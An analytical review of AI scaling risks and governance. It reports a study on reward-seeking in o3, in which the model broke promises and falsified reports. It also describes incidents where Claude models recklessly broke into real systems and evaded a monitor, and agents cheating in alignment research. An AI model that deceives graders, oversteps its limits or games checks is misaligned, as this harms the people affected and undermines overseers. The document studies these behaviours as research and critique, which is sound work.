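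*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) changed what a model had learned about its grader and users to test whose preferences influenced it more. The team, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, used four versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained both on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In the first copy's documents, the grader might prefer single quotation marks in code while users preferred double ones. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then did the same programming tasks, and the difference in their code showed whose preference had more influence. The team did not state the preferences in the prompt, because a model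 might have recognised that as a test.

The team repeated this for three features of coding style and for every pairing of four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, EU law. Later versions followed the grader more strongly when it was paired with any of the other three, on average over 14 sets of tasks. The balance among those three changed much less, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to the documents in general. The increase was clear on short Python problems but smaller and less certain on some other tasks.

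Another experiment tested honesty by having the model promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then giving it a chance to complete its task by breaking the promise. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other copy's documents described the reverse.

| Stage of training | Broke its promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing the task | Broke its promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Difference |
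|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version already broke its promise about 87% of the time before the extra training, so the documents did not teach it to lie. It became honest when the documents described a grader that rewarded honesty, which suggests its honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. The pattern was similar in a second task, where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports.

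This is good evidence that reward-seeking can grow during reinforcement learning, but weaker evidence that it usually does, because it comes from a single run and mostly from short programming tasks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 4 December 2026) reports that the same method did not find the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Olmo's training may have differed in some way that matters. The method may also have missed a real effect, since Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training many times and warn that a negative result on a new model would be hard to interpret.

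#### Why a trait might spread

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from four organisations, uses a mathematical framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, to explain why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. One of its predictions is that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many settings, including reward-seeking.

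Training on more varied tasks could favor reward-seeking reasoning, in which a model works out what the grader will reward, over tricks that work on only one kind of task. Suppose a developer runs a million training attempts. If they all involve one kind of task, a trick that works only on that task can earn a reward up to a million times. If the developer spreads the attempts evenly over a thousand kinds of task, each such trick can earn at most a thousand rewards, but reward-seeking reasoning could still earn a million. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which enough variety in training can make reward-seeking reasoning dominant even if it is very rare at first.

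But sincerely trying to do what the user asked also works on many kinds of task, so variety alone doesn't explain why training would favour reward-seeking. Reward-seeking has an advantage only when a task has a loophole, so that the grader rewards something other than what the developer intended. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games built with such loopholes, which models often learned to exploit without being told to. Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained in a way that let it cheat on programming tests. On one feature of coding style, this version shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

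Developers can reduce the risk of reward-seeking by removing loopholes, but more varied training gives them more tasks to inspect. Scaling up reinforcement learning could therefore make reward-seeking more common, even if model size made no difference.

### What happened in the 2026 security tests?

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had entered other organisations' computer systems during security tests. It had disclosed three of them on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), nine days after OpenAI announced that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case, reported by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after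 testers deliberately gave it internet access.

In the four incidents, the models were supposed to break into a fictional target. They were told that they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected. Anthropic identified two failings, which it calls biased reasoning and recklessness. The models tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet, and they kept pursuing the task even when doing so could cause harm.

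Claude Mythos 5 was the most worrying case. It uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and real systems installed it. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. When researchers reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the environment was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of Mythos 5 that were shown the same evidence without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise that it came from a real system.

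Anthropic found no coordination between models, no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight, so the incidents are not examples of a model seeking power for itself. They do support the premise that models' abilities are growing faster than people's means of checking them, because Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed that its models would behave so badly. When Anthropic later ran one of its monitoring programs on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, the program flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led the program to treat the surroundings as simulated. Without that reasoning, it flagged about half. Other monitors would have done better, and Anthropic says its newest ones reliably catch such behaviour. Anthropic was judging its own products, but it has also given the evaluation group METR access to its records and staff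 for an independent investigation.

The incidents do not show that such behaviour increases steadily with each new model. In a simulated version of the exercise, the older Claude Opus 4.6 did something severely harmful in 21% of runs and Mythos 5 in 82%, but the rate was lower for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 (31%) and Mythos 5.1 (33%). These rates are rough, because a model that treats the exercise as a simulation is right to do so, and because the testing program is designed to provoke bad behaviour.

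Anthropic thinks training explains part of the difference. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with exercises that taught the model to respect limits, for example by rewarding it for giving up when there was no legitimate way to finish. It trained another version without these exercises and chose that one, partly because employees found it much more usable. Anthropic now says leaving out the exercises was a mistake. It does not say it was trying to keep up with a rival, but any company that has to win customers has a reason to prefer the more usable version. The case shows how commercial pressure could weaken safety training even at a company that worries about catastrophe.

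### What could people do with a capable model?

A model can also be dangerous because of the people who use it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes malicious operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyberattacks, fraud, surveillance and biology. But society can recover from most fraud and hacking, so the premise about irreversible harm depends on rarer and more difficult projects.

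Biological weapons are the most common example. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. That summer, Hong and colleagues tested how much AI helps novices in a real laboratory (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The groups started with similar experience, averaging 4.3 and 4.6 on a 30-point scale.

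Only 5.2% of participants with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without, and the difference was not statistically significant. The AI group did better on most of the individual tasks, but none of those differences was significant either. The researchers pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is strong evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but it doesn't rule out a modest benefit or show what the models of late 2026 would do.

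AI helped novices much more when the work was on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The average score on one coding task rose from 0.167 to 0.778, but AI made no significant difference on a test of long written answers about viruses. A person can follow good advice and still handle cells badly, so the laboratory trial is the better guide to the danger from novices. Larger models could make that trial's results less reassuring by giving better advice, spotting mistakes in photographs or helping people who already have the practical skills.

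Hacking needs no such physical skill, so better models can make a difference there sooner. In April 2026 Anthropic let only selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in the model's ability to hack. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Epoch AI's June review of the public evidence, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It found less clear evidence that the model was better at finding flaws in practice. These findings count against the idea that the model had suddenly left all earlier ones behind, but defenders who had relied on the trend would still have had about seven months less to prepare than they expected.

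A company that keeps a dangerous model private gains only months, because open-weight models soon catch up with the best closed ones. Defenders can use that time to repair software, but a developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Competition makes this danger worse whether rivals catch up through scale, better methods or distillation.

### Would a capable model seek power?

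The best-known argument for existential risk is that some capable systems will try to take power from people, even without criminal misuse or an accident. In the version by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, developers will have strong incentives to build powerful systems that pursue goals, but giving those systems the right goals will be much harder than building systems that have the wrong goals and are still attractive to deploy. Some of the systems with the wrong goals will then seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. People usually support this prediction with instrumental convergence, the idea that power and resources are useful for almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will all pursue them.

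Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that this is enough to support the argument for existential risk. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An agent might also want some power without wanting to rule the world. The argument therefore requires a stronger claim, which he calls "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit": that many kinds of intelligent agent would probably pursue power so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control.

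Defenders of this claim point to programs that learned the wrong goal. One learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that many of these programs were very simple. Language models, by contrast, learn from text on nearly every subject. He expects such mistakes to become fewer and smaller as systems grow more capable and train in more varied settings. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

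A model that gives the right moral answer may still do the wrong thing. In one test by Højmark and colleagues, the late version of o3 described its plan as "explicit deception" in its reasoning and then carried it out. Anthropic reports that in a business test, Claude Fable 5 found excuses for fixing prices after calling the practice unethical. Moral understanding is therefore a weaker safeguard than Thorstad's example suggests, although he could fairly answer that breaking a promise about an editing tool is very different from overthrowing humanity. Still, a reckless model could do enormous damage without seeking power.

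#### The mathematical argument

Other defenders rely on theorems. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, keeping options open is the best strategy for most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes. An agent that shuts down has no further options, so staying on is better under most of these assignments. In a simplified example, an agent can either shut down or stay on and choose one of nine other outcomes. If each of the ten outcomes gets a different value at random, shutdown will be the best choice only one time in ten.

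Thorstad objects that developers do not assign goals at random. Similarly, a person who helps an old lady across the street is not merely lucky to prefer that to robbing her, however many crimes were possible. He also proposes replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. Because Dreamland offers so many options, the theorem implies that agents will tend to enter it. If real agents would do so, developers have an easy way to make them safe. If they would stay out because they see that entering is much the same as shutting down, the number of options is a poor guide to what they will do.

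This is a convincing reason not to use the theorem to predict what trained models will do. Experiments such as those on o3 are a better way to find out which aims training produces. They give some reason to expect models that try to please their graders. Højmark and colleagues suggest that, in the extreme, such a model might try to seize control of the grading process, but their experiments do not show that.

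Thorstad's point that useful things are not always worth pursuing whatever the consequences applies to models of every size. If models make fewer mistakes about goals as they grow more capable, as he claims, his objection should get stronger with scale. The lower rates of harm in Anthropic's newer models fit this prediction, but the o3 run does not, because more training made the model more sensitive to the grader. The objection may therefore remain strong as pretraining runs grow, but weaken if developers get most new ability from reinforcement learning on tasks with loopholes.

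### Would people have time to stop it?

Even a model that sought power would face physical obstacles. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay in the magazine *Noema*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues consider extinction by a superintelligent AI possible but very unlikely. They argue that one species drives another to extinction by competing for resources, hunting it or changing its environment, and that AI is in no position to do any of these. AI depends on people to mine metals, make chips, run power plants and build data centres, and a superintelligent system would presumably recognise this and try to keep people alive. To do without them, it would need a fully automated economy. Robotics is advancing much more slowly than software, and each major step towards such an economy would give people a chance to intervene.

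Dependence on people would restrain a system that plans carefully for its own survival, but not a reckless model or a person using a model to start a pandemic. Richards and colleagues accept that flawed AI could contribute to millions of deaths, for instance through nuclear weapons, and say this wouldn't require superintelligence. Their argument is therefore much stronger against a machine takeover than against catastrophe in general.

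The chances to intervene also help only if people notice and act. One of the four Claude incidents happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August. A robot factory is much harder to overlook than a few hours of activity on a computer network, so physical checkpoints should work better than digital ones. But noticing may not be enough when each further step towards automation is profitable. People might also hand over control gradually and willingly, without any step looking like a takeover.

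Richards and colleagues compare the fear of extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinitely bad hell is reason enough to believe in God. They are right that an infinite harm would outweigh every other concern, however small its probability. But extinction doesn't have to be infinitely bad to be worth taking seriously. A 1% chance of killing 8 billion people means 80 million expected deaths. The disagreement is over whether the probability is anywhere near 1%, and we can't determine that probability from the incidents or the experiments.

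Larger models do not by themselves remove the need for mines, chip factories and power plants. They could weaken the objection indirectly, by speeding up robotics or helping companies automate their supply chains. However, scaling also makes intervention easier, because a frontier training run that needs hundreds of thousands of chips also needs buildings and power lines that governments can see and inspect. If better methods allowed an equally dangerous model to be trained on a small cluster, governments would find it much harder to detect the danger in advance.

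## Does safety require larger models, a halt, or neither?

People who agree that scaling could end in catastrophe still disagree about what to do. Anthropic thinks careful companies should keep building frontier models, while Yudkowsky and Soares think governments should forbid it. Gebru, Bender and others who put present harms first want companies held accountable for the systems they already sell, whatever the systems' size.

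### Why a careful company would build frontier models

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives four reasons for doing safety research on frontier models. The most serious failures may appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers need to see how failures and remedies change as models grow. And if large models are very dangerous, only experiments on them are likely to produce convincing evidence of the danger.

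Anthropic had in mind methods such as Constitutional AI and debate. In Constitutional AI, a model criticises its own answers against a list of written principles and then trains on the corrected versions. In debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question and a judge picks the winner. Neither method works if the model cannot recognise a fault in an answer. Anthropic also pointed to sudden, unpredictable changes as models grow, but Schaeffer's work on test scores has since weakened that argument.

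These are good reasons to study the most capable models that exist, but not every company that cares about safety has to train one, because a developer could give outside researchers access. Anthropic's case for building its own depends more on influence, since it wants an organisation that can quickly put safety research into real products. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, calls the strategy a "calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, Anthropic would rather have safety-focused developers at the frontier than leave it to others.

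The bet looks worse if Anthropic's own models make powerful AI arrive sooner, or if governments could agree to stop it. In 2023 the company wrote that it had to avoid speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology. It had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but held it back until the best public models had nearly caught up. It also wrote that if safety proved nearly impossible to solve, it might turn its efforts to safety research and to halting AI progress in the meantime.

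### What competition did to a promise to pause

Critics reply that a company at the frontier has to keep up with its rivals, which speeds up the race and makes the company less cautious over time. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risks, offers some evidence for this. In the first version, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach a new level of dangerous ability before the company had suitable safeguards.

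Anthropic dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund explain that the company's main justification was that if it slowed down alone, less responsible developers could take the lead, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic had already used this argument to justify being at the frontier. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

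Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons when it announced the change. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high. Laboratory studies take so long that more powerful models are available before the studies finish. The highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible" according to a report by the research organisation RAND.

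The old promise was also weaker than many people thought, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to prefer it to a promise the company would not keep. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and began publishing regular reports on the overall risk from its models, but Williams and Freund think the company is now more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. They also fear that other companies will use the change as an excuse. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers believe Anthropic broke its commitments.

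Anthropic has, however, influenced others. Eleven more companies adopted similar frameworks after 2023, and the frameworks helped shape laws in California, New York and the European Union. The record supports both Anthropic's claim that a frontier company can spread safety practices and the critics' claim that such a company will not stop on its own. Nobody has measured how much Anthropic's models have sped up its rivals.

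In September 2026 Amodei asked the AI industry to slow down. He warned that large groups of AI agents outside human control might seize the internet within six months, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) links his appeal to wider unrest in the industry. A few days earlier the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had left OpenAI for Anthropic, quit the field and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". More than 1,000 AI workers had petitioned the American government for regulation.

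*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that on 30 November Amodei disclosed a delay in training. In the essay he published that day, he still called a pause infeasible and undesirable. But a week later, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reported that he would support one if it came with a verifiable global freeze that included China. His disagreement with people who want a halt is now partly about whether such a freeze is achievable.

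### Do fixes found on small models work on large ones?

If researchers could do most safety work on small models, a careful company would have less reason to build large ones. The best recent evidence comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). They had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. These misbehaviours included deception, social bias and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief.

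For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, apply it for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and see how the model's test scores changed. The agents were not allowed to copy a stronger model's behaviour, so any gain had to come from the method. The team rejected methods that made the small model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

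The team measured success by the share of the possible improvement a method achieved. If a model's score rises from 60% to 80%, the method has closed half the gap to a perfect score. They combined the results of three to five tests by multiplying them and taking a root, so a method that brought no improvement on one test scored zero overall, whatever its other results.

For all ten failures, the top-ranked method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The methods the team chose for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger than the ones the agents started with. But even these larger models are small. Kimi K3 has at least 400 times as many parameters as any of the starting models.

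Chen and colleagues ran two experiments closer to the frontier. In the first, agents worked directly on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters and reduced all ten failures together. In the second, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the model scored 65% in an automated audit of its behaviour. The released Opus 4.8, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The 65% may be inflated, because the team used the same audit to choose the best attempt and the early version had already received some training in good behaviour.

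So research on small models can produce useful safety methods, at least for failures that small models already show. This also casts doubt on Anthropic's 2023 claim that some methods need large models. Nearly three quarters of the agents' methods used the small model's own answers as training data, which suggests that models of this size can now help correct themselves.

But the experiment supports Anthropic in another way, because frontier models did the research. The best AI method beat the best idea from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven failures for which people had submitted ideas. The comparison was not quite fair, since only the agents could revise their ideas after seeing results. However, an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person. If AI agents end up doing much of the safety research, access to capable models will matter even for research on small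 ones.

People also already knew how to measure the ten failures. A model with 2 billion parameters could not have carried out the break-ins of 2026, so nobody could have discovered Claude's recklessness by studying a model that small. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements persist through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is when reward-seeking grew in OpenAI's o3.

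Using AI agents as researchers brings its own risks. Chen and colleagues caught them cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to get a lucky score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) treats unintentional errors as the greater concern. Much safety research involves vague questions with no clear score, and AI agents could make systematic errors there that neither they nor people notice, which would lead developers to believe that a dangerous model was safe.

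Anthropic is therefore right that some failures can only be studied in capable models. But this does not show anyone needs a model more capable than today's. If the worst failures appear only near or above human ability, a company has to create the danger to study it, and each new generation of models would give it the same reason to build the next.

### Safety scores that rise with ability

Larger models often do better on safety tests, and companies might also use this to defend scaling. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of models' safety test scores with their general ability and found that many safety scores rose with both ability and training compute. A company could therefore pass off an ordinary improvement in ability as progress on safety, which is what the title means.

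For example, a model that knows more facts will usually do better on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. But a model that knows that vaccines do not cause autism may still lie when lying would help it finish a task. *Safetywashing* proposes that researchers define safety goals that can be measured separately from general ability.

Scaling may well make models safer by reducing failures caused by a lack of knowledge. A doctor, for example, is better off consulting a model that can identify drug interactions. But greater ability also increases the harm a model could do if it acted recklessly or if a criminal used it, so a higher safety score does not by itself mean less risk.

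Later work comes closer to separating the two. Chen and colleagues compared each model with itself before and after half an hour of extra training, so a large increase in general ability is unlikely to explain their results. Zhao and colleagues found that explicit bias fell as Llama models grew while implicit bias rose, so whether scaling seems to help can depend on the choice of test. A newer problem is that recent models more often recognise tests, so a capable model may score well partly because it recognises that it is being tested.

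### From a six-month pause to a treaty

Eight days after GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, asked all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), proposed that companies and independent experts use the time to write shared safety rules, which outside auditors would check. It called for governments to impose a moratorium if companies did not quickly agree to pause. The letter has 31,810 signatures. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) explains that other AI research could have continued during the pause, as could the use of products already on the market.

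No leading company paused. Spinellis, in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, objected that the pause would mainly hold back OpenAI while its competitors caught up, including companies where some of the signatories worked. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote *Stochastic Parrots*, said it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. A limit on training compute would have been easier to check, but compute does not measure how powerful a model is.

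Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published the same month, he called on governments to shut down all large clusters of AI chips. He also wanted a ceiling on the compute anyone could use for training, to be lowered as training methods became more efficient.

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for an open-ended ban on developing superintelligence, to last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable, along with strong public support. One of the institute's pages lists 71,390 signatures and another lists 134,015. According to the institute's newsletter, the signatories include eight Nobel laureates, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and politicians as far apart as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice.

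The statement does not mention compute or model size. A company could keep scaling and say it was not building superintelligence, and the statement gives no test for whether it was. A working ban would need a more precise rule.

#### How a ban would work

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose such a rule in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded and Soares leads. They want to stop well before superintelligence because nobody can predict which training run will produce a dangerous ability. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to control everyone who could run it as well as everyone who could train another.

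Their agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, uses the same thresholds. The ban would cover training models far below the frontier. Falcon 180B was trained with about four times as much compute as the limit allows, and Grok 4 with about 500 times as much. People could keep using existing models.

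Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. At half its maximum speed, a cluster of 16 H100s would take about 15 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and four years to reach 10^24. A small company could therefore own an unmonitored cluster and start a training run that it had to declare, but it would struggle to finish a forbidden one.

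The agreement would also prohibit some research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would match a 10^25 FLOP run from about two years earlier. Without limits on research, inspectors would have to watch ever smaller clusters and eventually home computers. The proposal relies on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to find forbidden research, and on relatively few people having the skills to do it.

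#### Rivals and enforcement

A country that stopped alone might achieve little. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. An agreement between the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, might last a couple of years. Kimi K3.1 Pro's three-month lag suggests that the lead of American public models has since shrunk further. But if Chinese companies rely heavily on distilling American models, an American pause would slow them too.

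This is why Amodei's condition and MIRI's plan both include China. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai similarly says that a proposal for a conditional pause implies that both the United States and China would have to take part.

Enforcement could itself be dangerous. Scher and colleagues would begin with diplomacy and sanctions against a country that broke the rules, then let other countries disrupt its project. Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre with an airstrike. A mistaken accusation could start a war, and a secret project might still succeed.

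Critics also worry that governments would misuse the power to track chips and question researchers. Scher and colleagues admit the risk but consider the present course worse, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. That answer will persuade only readers who think someone is likely to build superintelligence fairly soon, because otherwise the treaty has large, certain drawbacks and an uncertain benefit. Scher and colleagues also concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and suggest starting with smaller steps such as transparency between governments.

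### What a compute threshold catches

Governments were using compute thresholds before anyone proposed this treaty, usually to decide which companies must test their models and report the results. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act and California's law SB 53 also use compute thresholds. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) proposed combining a compute threshold with a test of the developer's size.

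| Rule | Training compute | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's proposed agreement | Above 10^22 FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| MIRI's proposed agreement | Above 10^24 FLOP | No training at all |
| EU AI Act | Above 10^25 FLOP | Testing, risk reduction and incident reports |
| Anthropic's proposal, June 2026 | Above 10^25 FLOP, if the developer earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research | Measures against catastrophic risks |
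| SB 53 in California | Above 10^26 FLOP | Incident reports, and a published safety framework from developers with revenue over $500 million |
| Biden's order, revoked in 2025 | Above 10^26 FLOP | Reports to the government |

Hooker thinks compute tracks risk too poorly for this purpose, and pointed out in 2024 that none of these policies included a reason for choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over another number. No model in use at the time had passed the American threshold, yet much smaller models already produced toxic text and leaked personal details from their training data. A threshold aimed at future dangers can therefore exclude most of the systems that are harming people now.

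Training compute also does not account for longer reasoning or distillation, either of which can make a model below the threshold more capable. A rule that ranked models by training compute would probably have rated GPT-5 less dangerous than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was more useful.

Hooker suggests a threshold that is adjusted each year to cover a fixed share of new models, combined with several measures of what the models can do. This would keep up with progress better than a fixed number. But a rule covering the top few per cent would exempt most new models even if all of them were dangerous, and would burden some developers even if all were harmless.

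The best defence of compute thresholds is that a developer can estimate compute before training begins but can test a model's abilities only afterwards. A threshold used as a filter only has to identify the models that deserve a closer look, and it spares universities and small companies the paperwork. It works much less well as a ban, because it then has to separate safe models from dangerous ones by itself. Anthropic partly agrees with Hooker, writing in its proposal that the compute needed for a dangerous model may fall and that a threshold based on abilities may make sense later.

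### Making companies answer for the systems they sell

The pause letter cited *Stochastic Parrots* in its first footnote. Nine days after the letter appeared, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) rejected it in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as marking synthetic media, but called the rest "fearmongering and AI hype". They said the letter ignored harms already under way, including worker exploitation, data theft and the concentration of power in a few hands.

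They also disputed that the only choice is how fast to go. In their view, companies choose to race towards larger models for profit, and regulation can change that choice. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and the design of their models, make it clear when media is synthetic, and take responsibility for what their products generate. And they wanted the people most affected to have a say, such as gig workers, migrants facing automated border controls, and artists whose work companies had taken.

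None of this requires anyone to predict what the next model will do, but it does affect scaling. A law requiring developers to document all their training data could limit scaling without mentioning compute, because complying would cost far more for the 15 trillion tokens Meta used for Llama 3 than for a small dataset.

#### Using laws that already exist

Discrimination law already applies to many uses of AI, regardless of the model's size. In the United States, an employer can be liable for a hiring method that disproportionately rejects one racial group, even if the effect is unintended, unless the employer can show that the method is necessary for the job. If a model recommends interviews for 50 of 100 White applicants and 30 of 100 Black applicants, the second rate is 60% of the first. As a rule of thumb, regulators treat anything below 80% as a warning sign.

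These laws can also apply to the company that supplies the software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, sued the software company Workday after employers that used its screening tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs. In July 2024 a federal judge allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. Consumer law can work similarly. In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The EU's new product liability rules, which cover products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product.

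Proving a case is difficult. A rejected applicant may not know that a model was involved, and rarely has the figures for other applicants. Prejudice against African American English is even harder to challenge, because American law protects race rather than dialect, so the applicant would have to show that dialect was a proxy for race. Enforcement also depends on politics. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases that rest on unequal effects without proof of intent, though individuals can still sue.

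Liability works best when harms are visible and limited, and is much weaker against a catastrophe. A company that caused a pandemic could not pay for the damage, so the threat of a lawsuit would deter it too little, and no court could compensate people after extinction. Gebru and colleagues would answer that such dangers are hypothetical, but reckless behavior by models that nobody intended is no longer purely speculative, since models broke into real companies' systems in 2026.

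#### Small models that communities control

Some communities have built what they need without a frontier model. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, wanted software to transcribe its recordings of te reo Māori, the Māori language. In 2018 it ran a competition in which about 2,500 people read sentences aloud, producing roughly 300 hours of labelled speech within ten days. Its software now transcribes the language with about 92% accuracy. Te Hiku lets others use the data only under a licence meant to ensure that Māori benefit from it.

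Te Hiku's speech recogniser addresses several of the complaints in *Stochastic Parrots*. The people who supplied the data agreed to it and know what it contains, and the speakers of the language control the result. Local trust mattered more than compute, because a large company would have struggled to persuade so many people to take part. However, Te Hiku depended on open-source software and chips from large technology companies, and a speech recogniser cannot draft a letter or explain a medical form.

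Communities can build small models, such as a good Māori transcription system, as alternatives to products that serve them badly. But even hundreds of these models wouldn't stop anyone else from training a dangerous one, so people who fear a catastrophe will also want rules for frontier companies.

### What they could all accept, and what governments had adopted

The three groups agree most on disclosure. Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its models, the pause letter called for independent audits, and Gebru and colleagues called for documentation of data and design. They want different information, but one law could require a company to disclose its training data, its treatment of data workers and its tests for dangerous abilities. None of the groups has an obvious reason to oppose mandatory reporting of serious accidents or protection for whistleblowers. The pause letter and the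 reply to it also both call for synthetic media to be marked and for companies to be held responsible for harm.

The sides in this dispute are likely to disagree about what should happen when a risk report contains bad news. Under Anthropic's current policy, the company can conclude that the risk from the whole industry is unacceptably high and still release its model. The policy requires outside experts to review the company's risk report only in narrow circumstances, so the company judges much of its own work. People who want a halt would give someone else the power to block a release. Gebru and colleagues would ask whether anyone had consulted the people who bear the harm.

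By late 2026, governments had done more to require disclosure than to restrain development. California's SB 53 took effect in January, and New York had passed a similar law, the RAISE Act. Both require large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, but neither limits model size.

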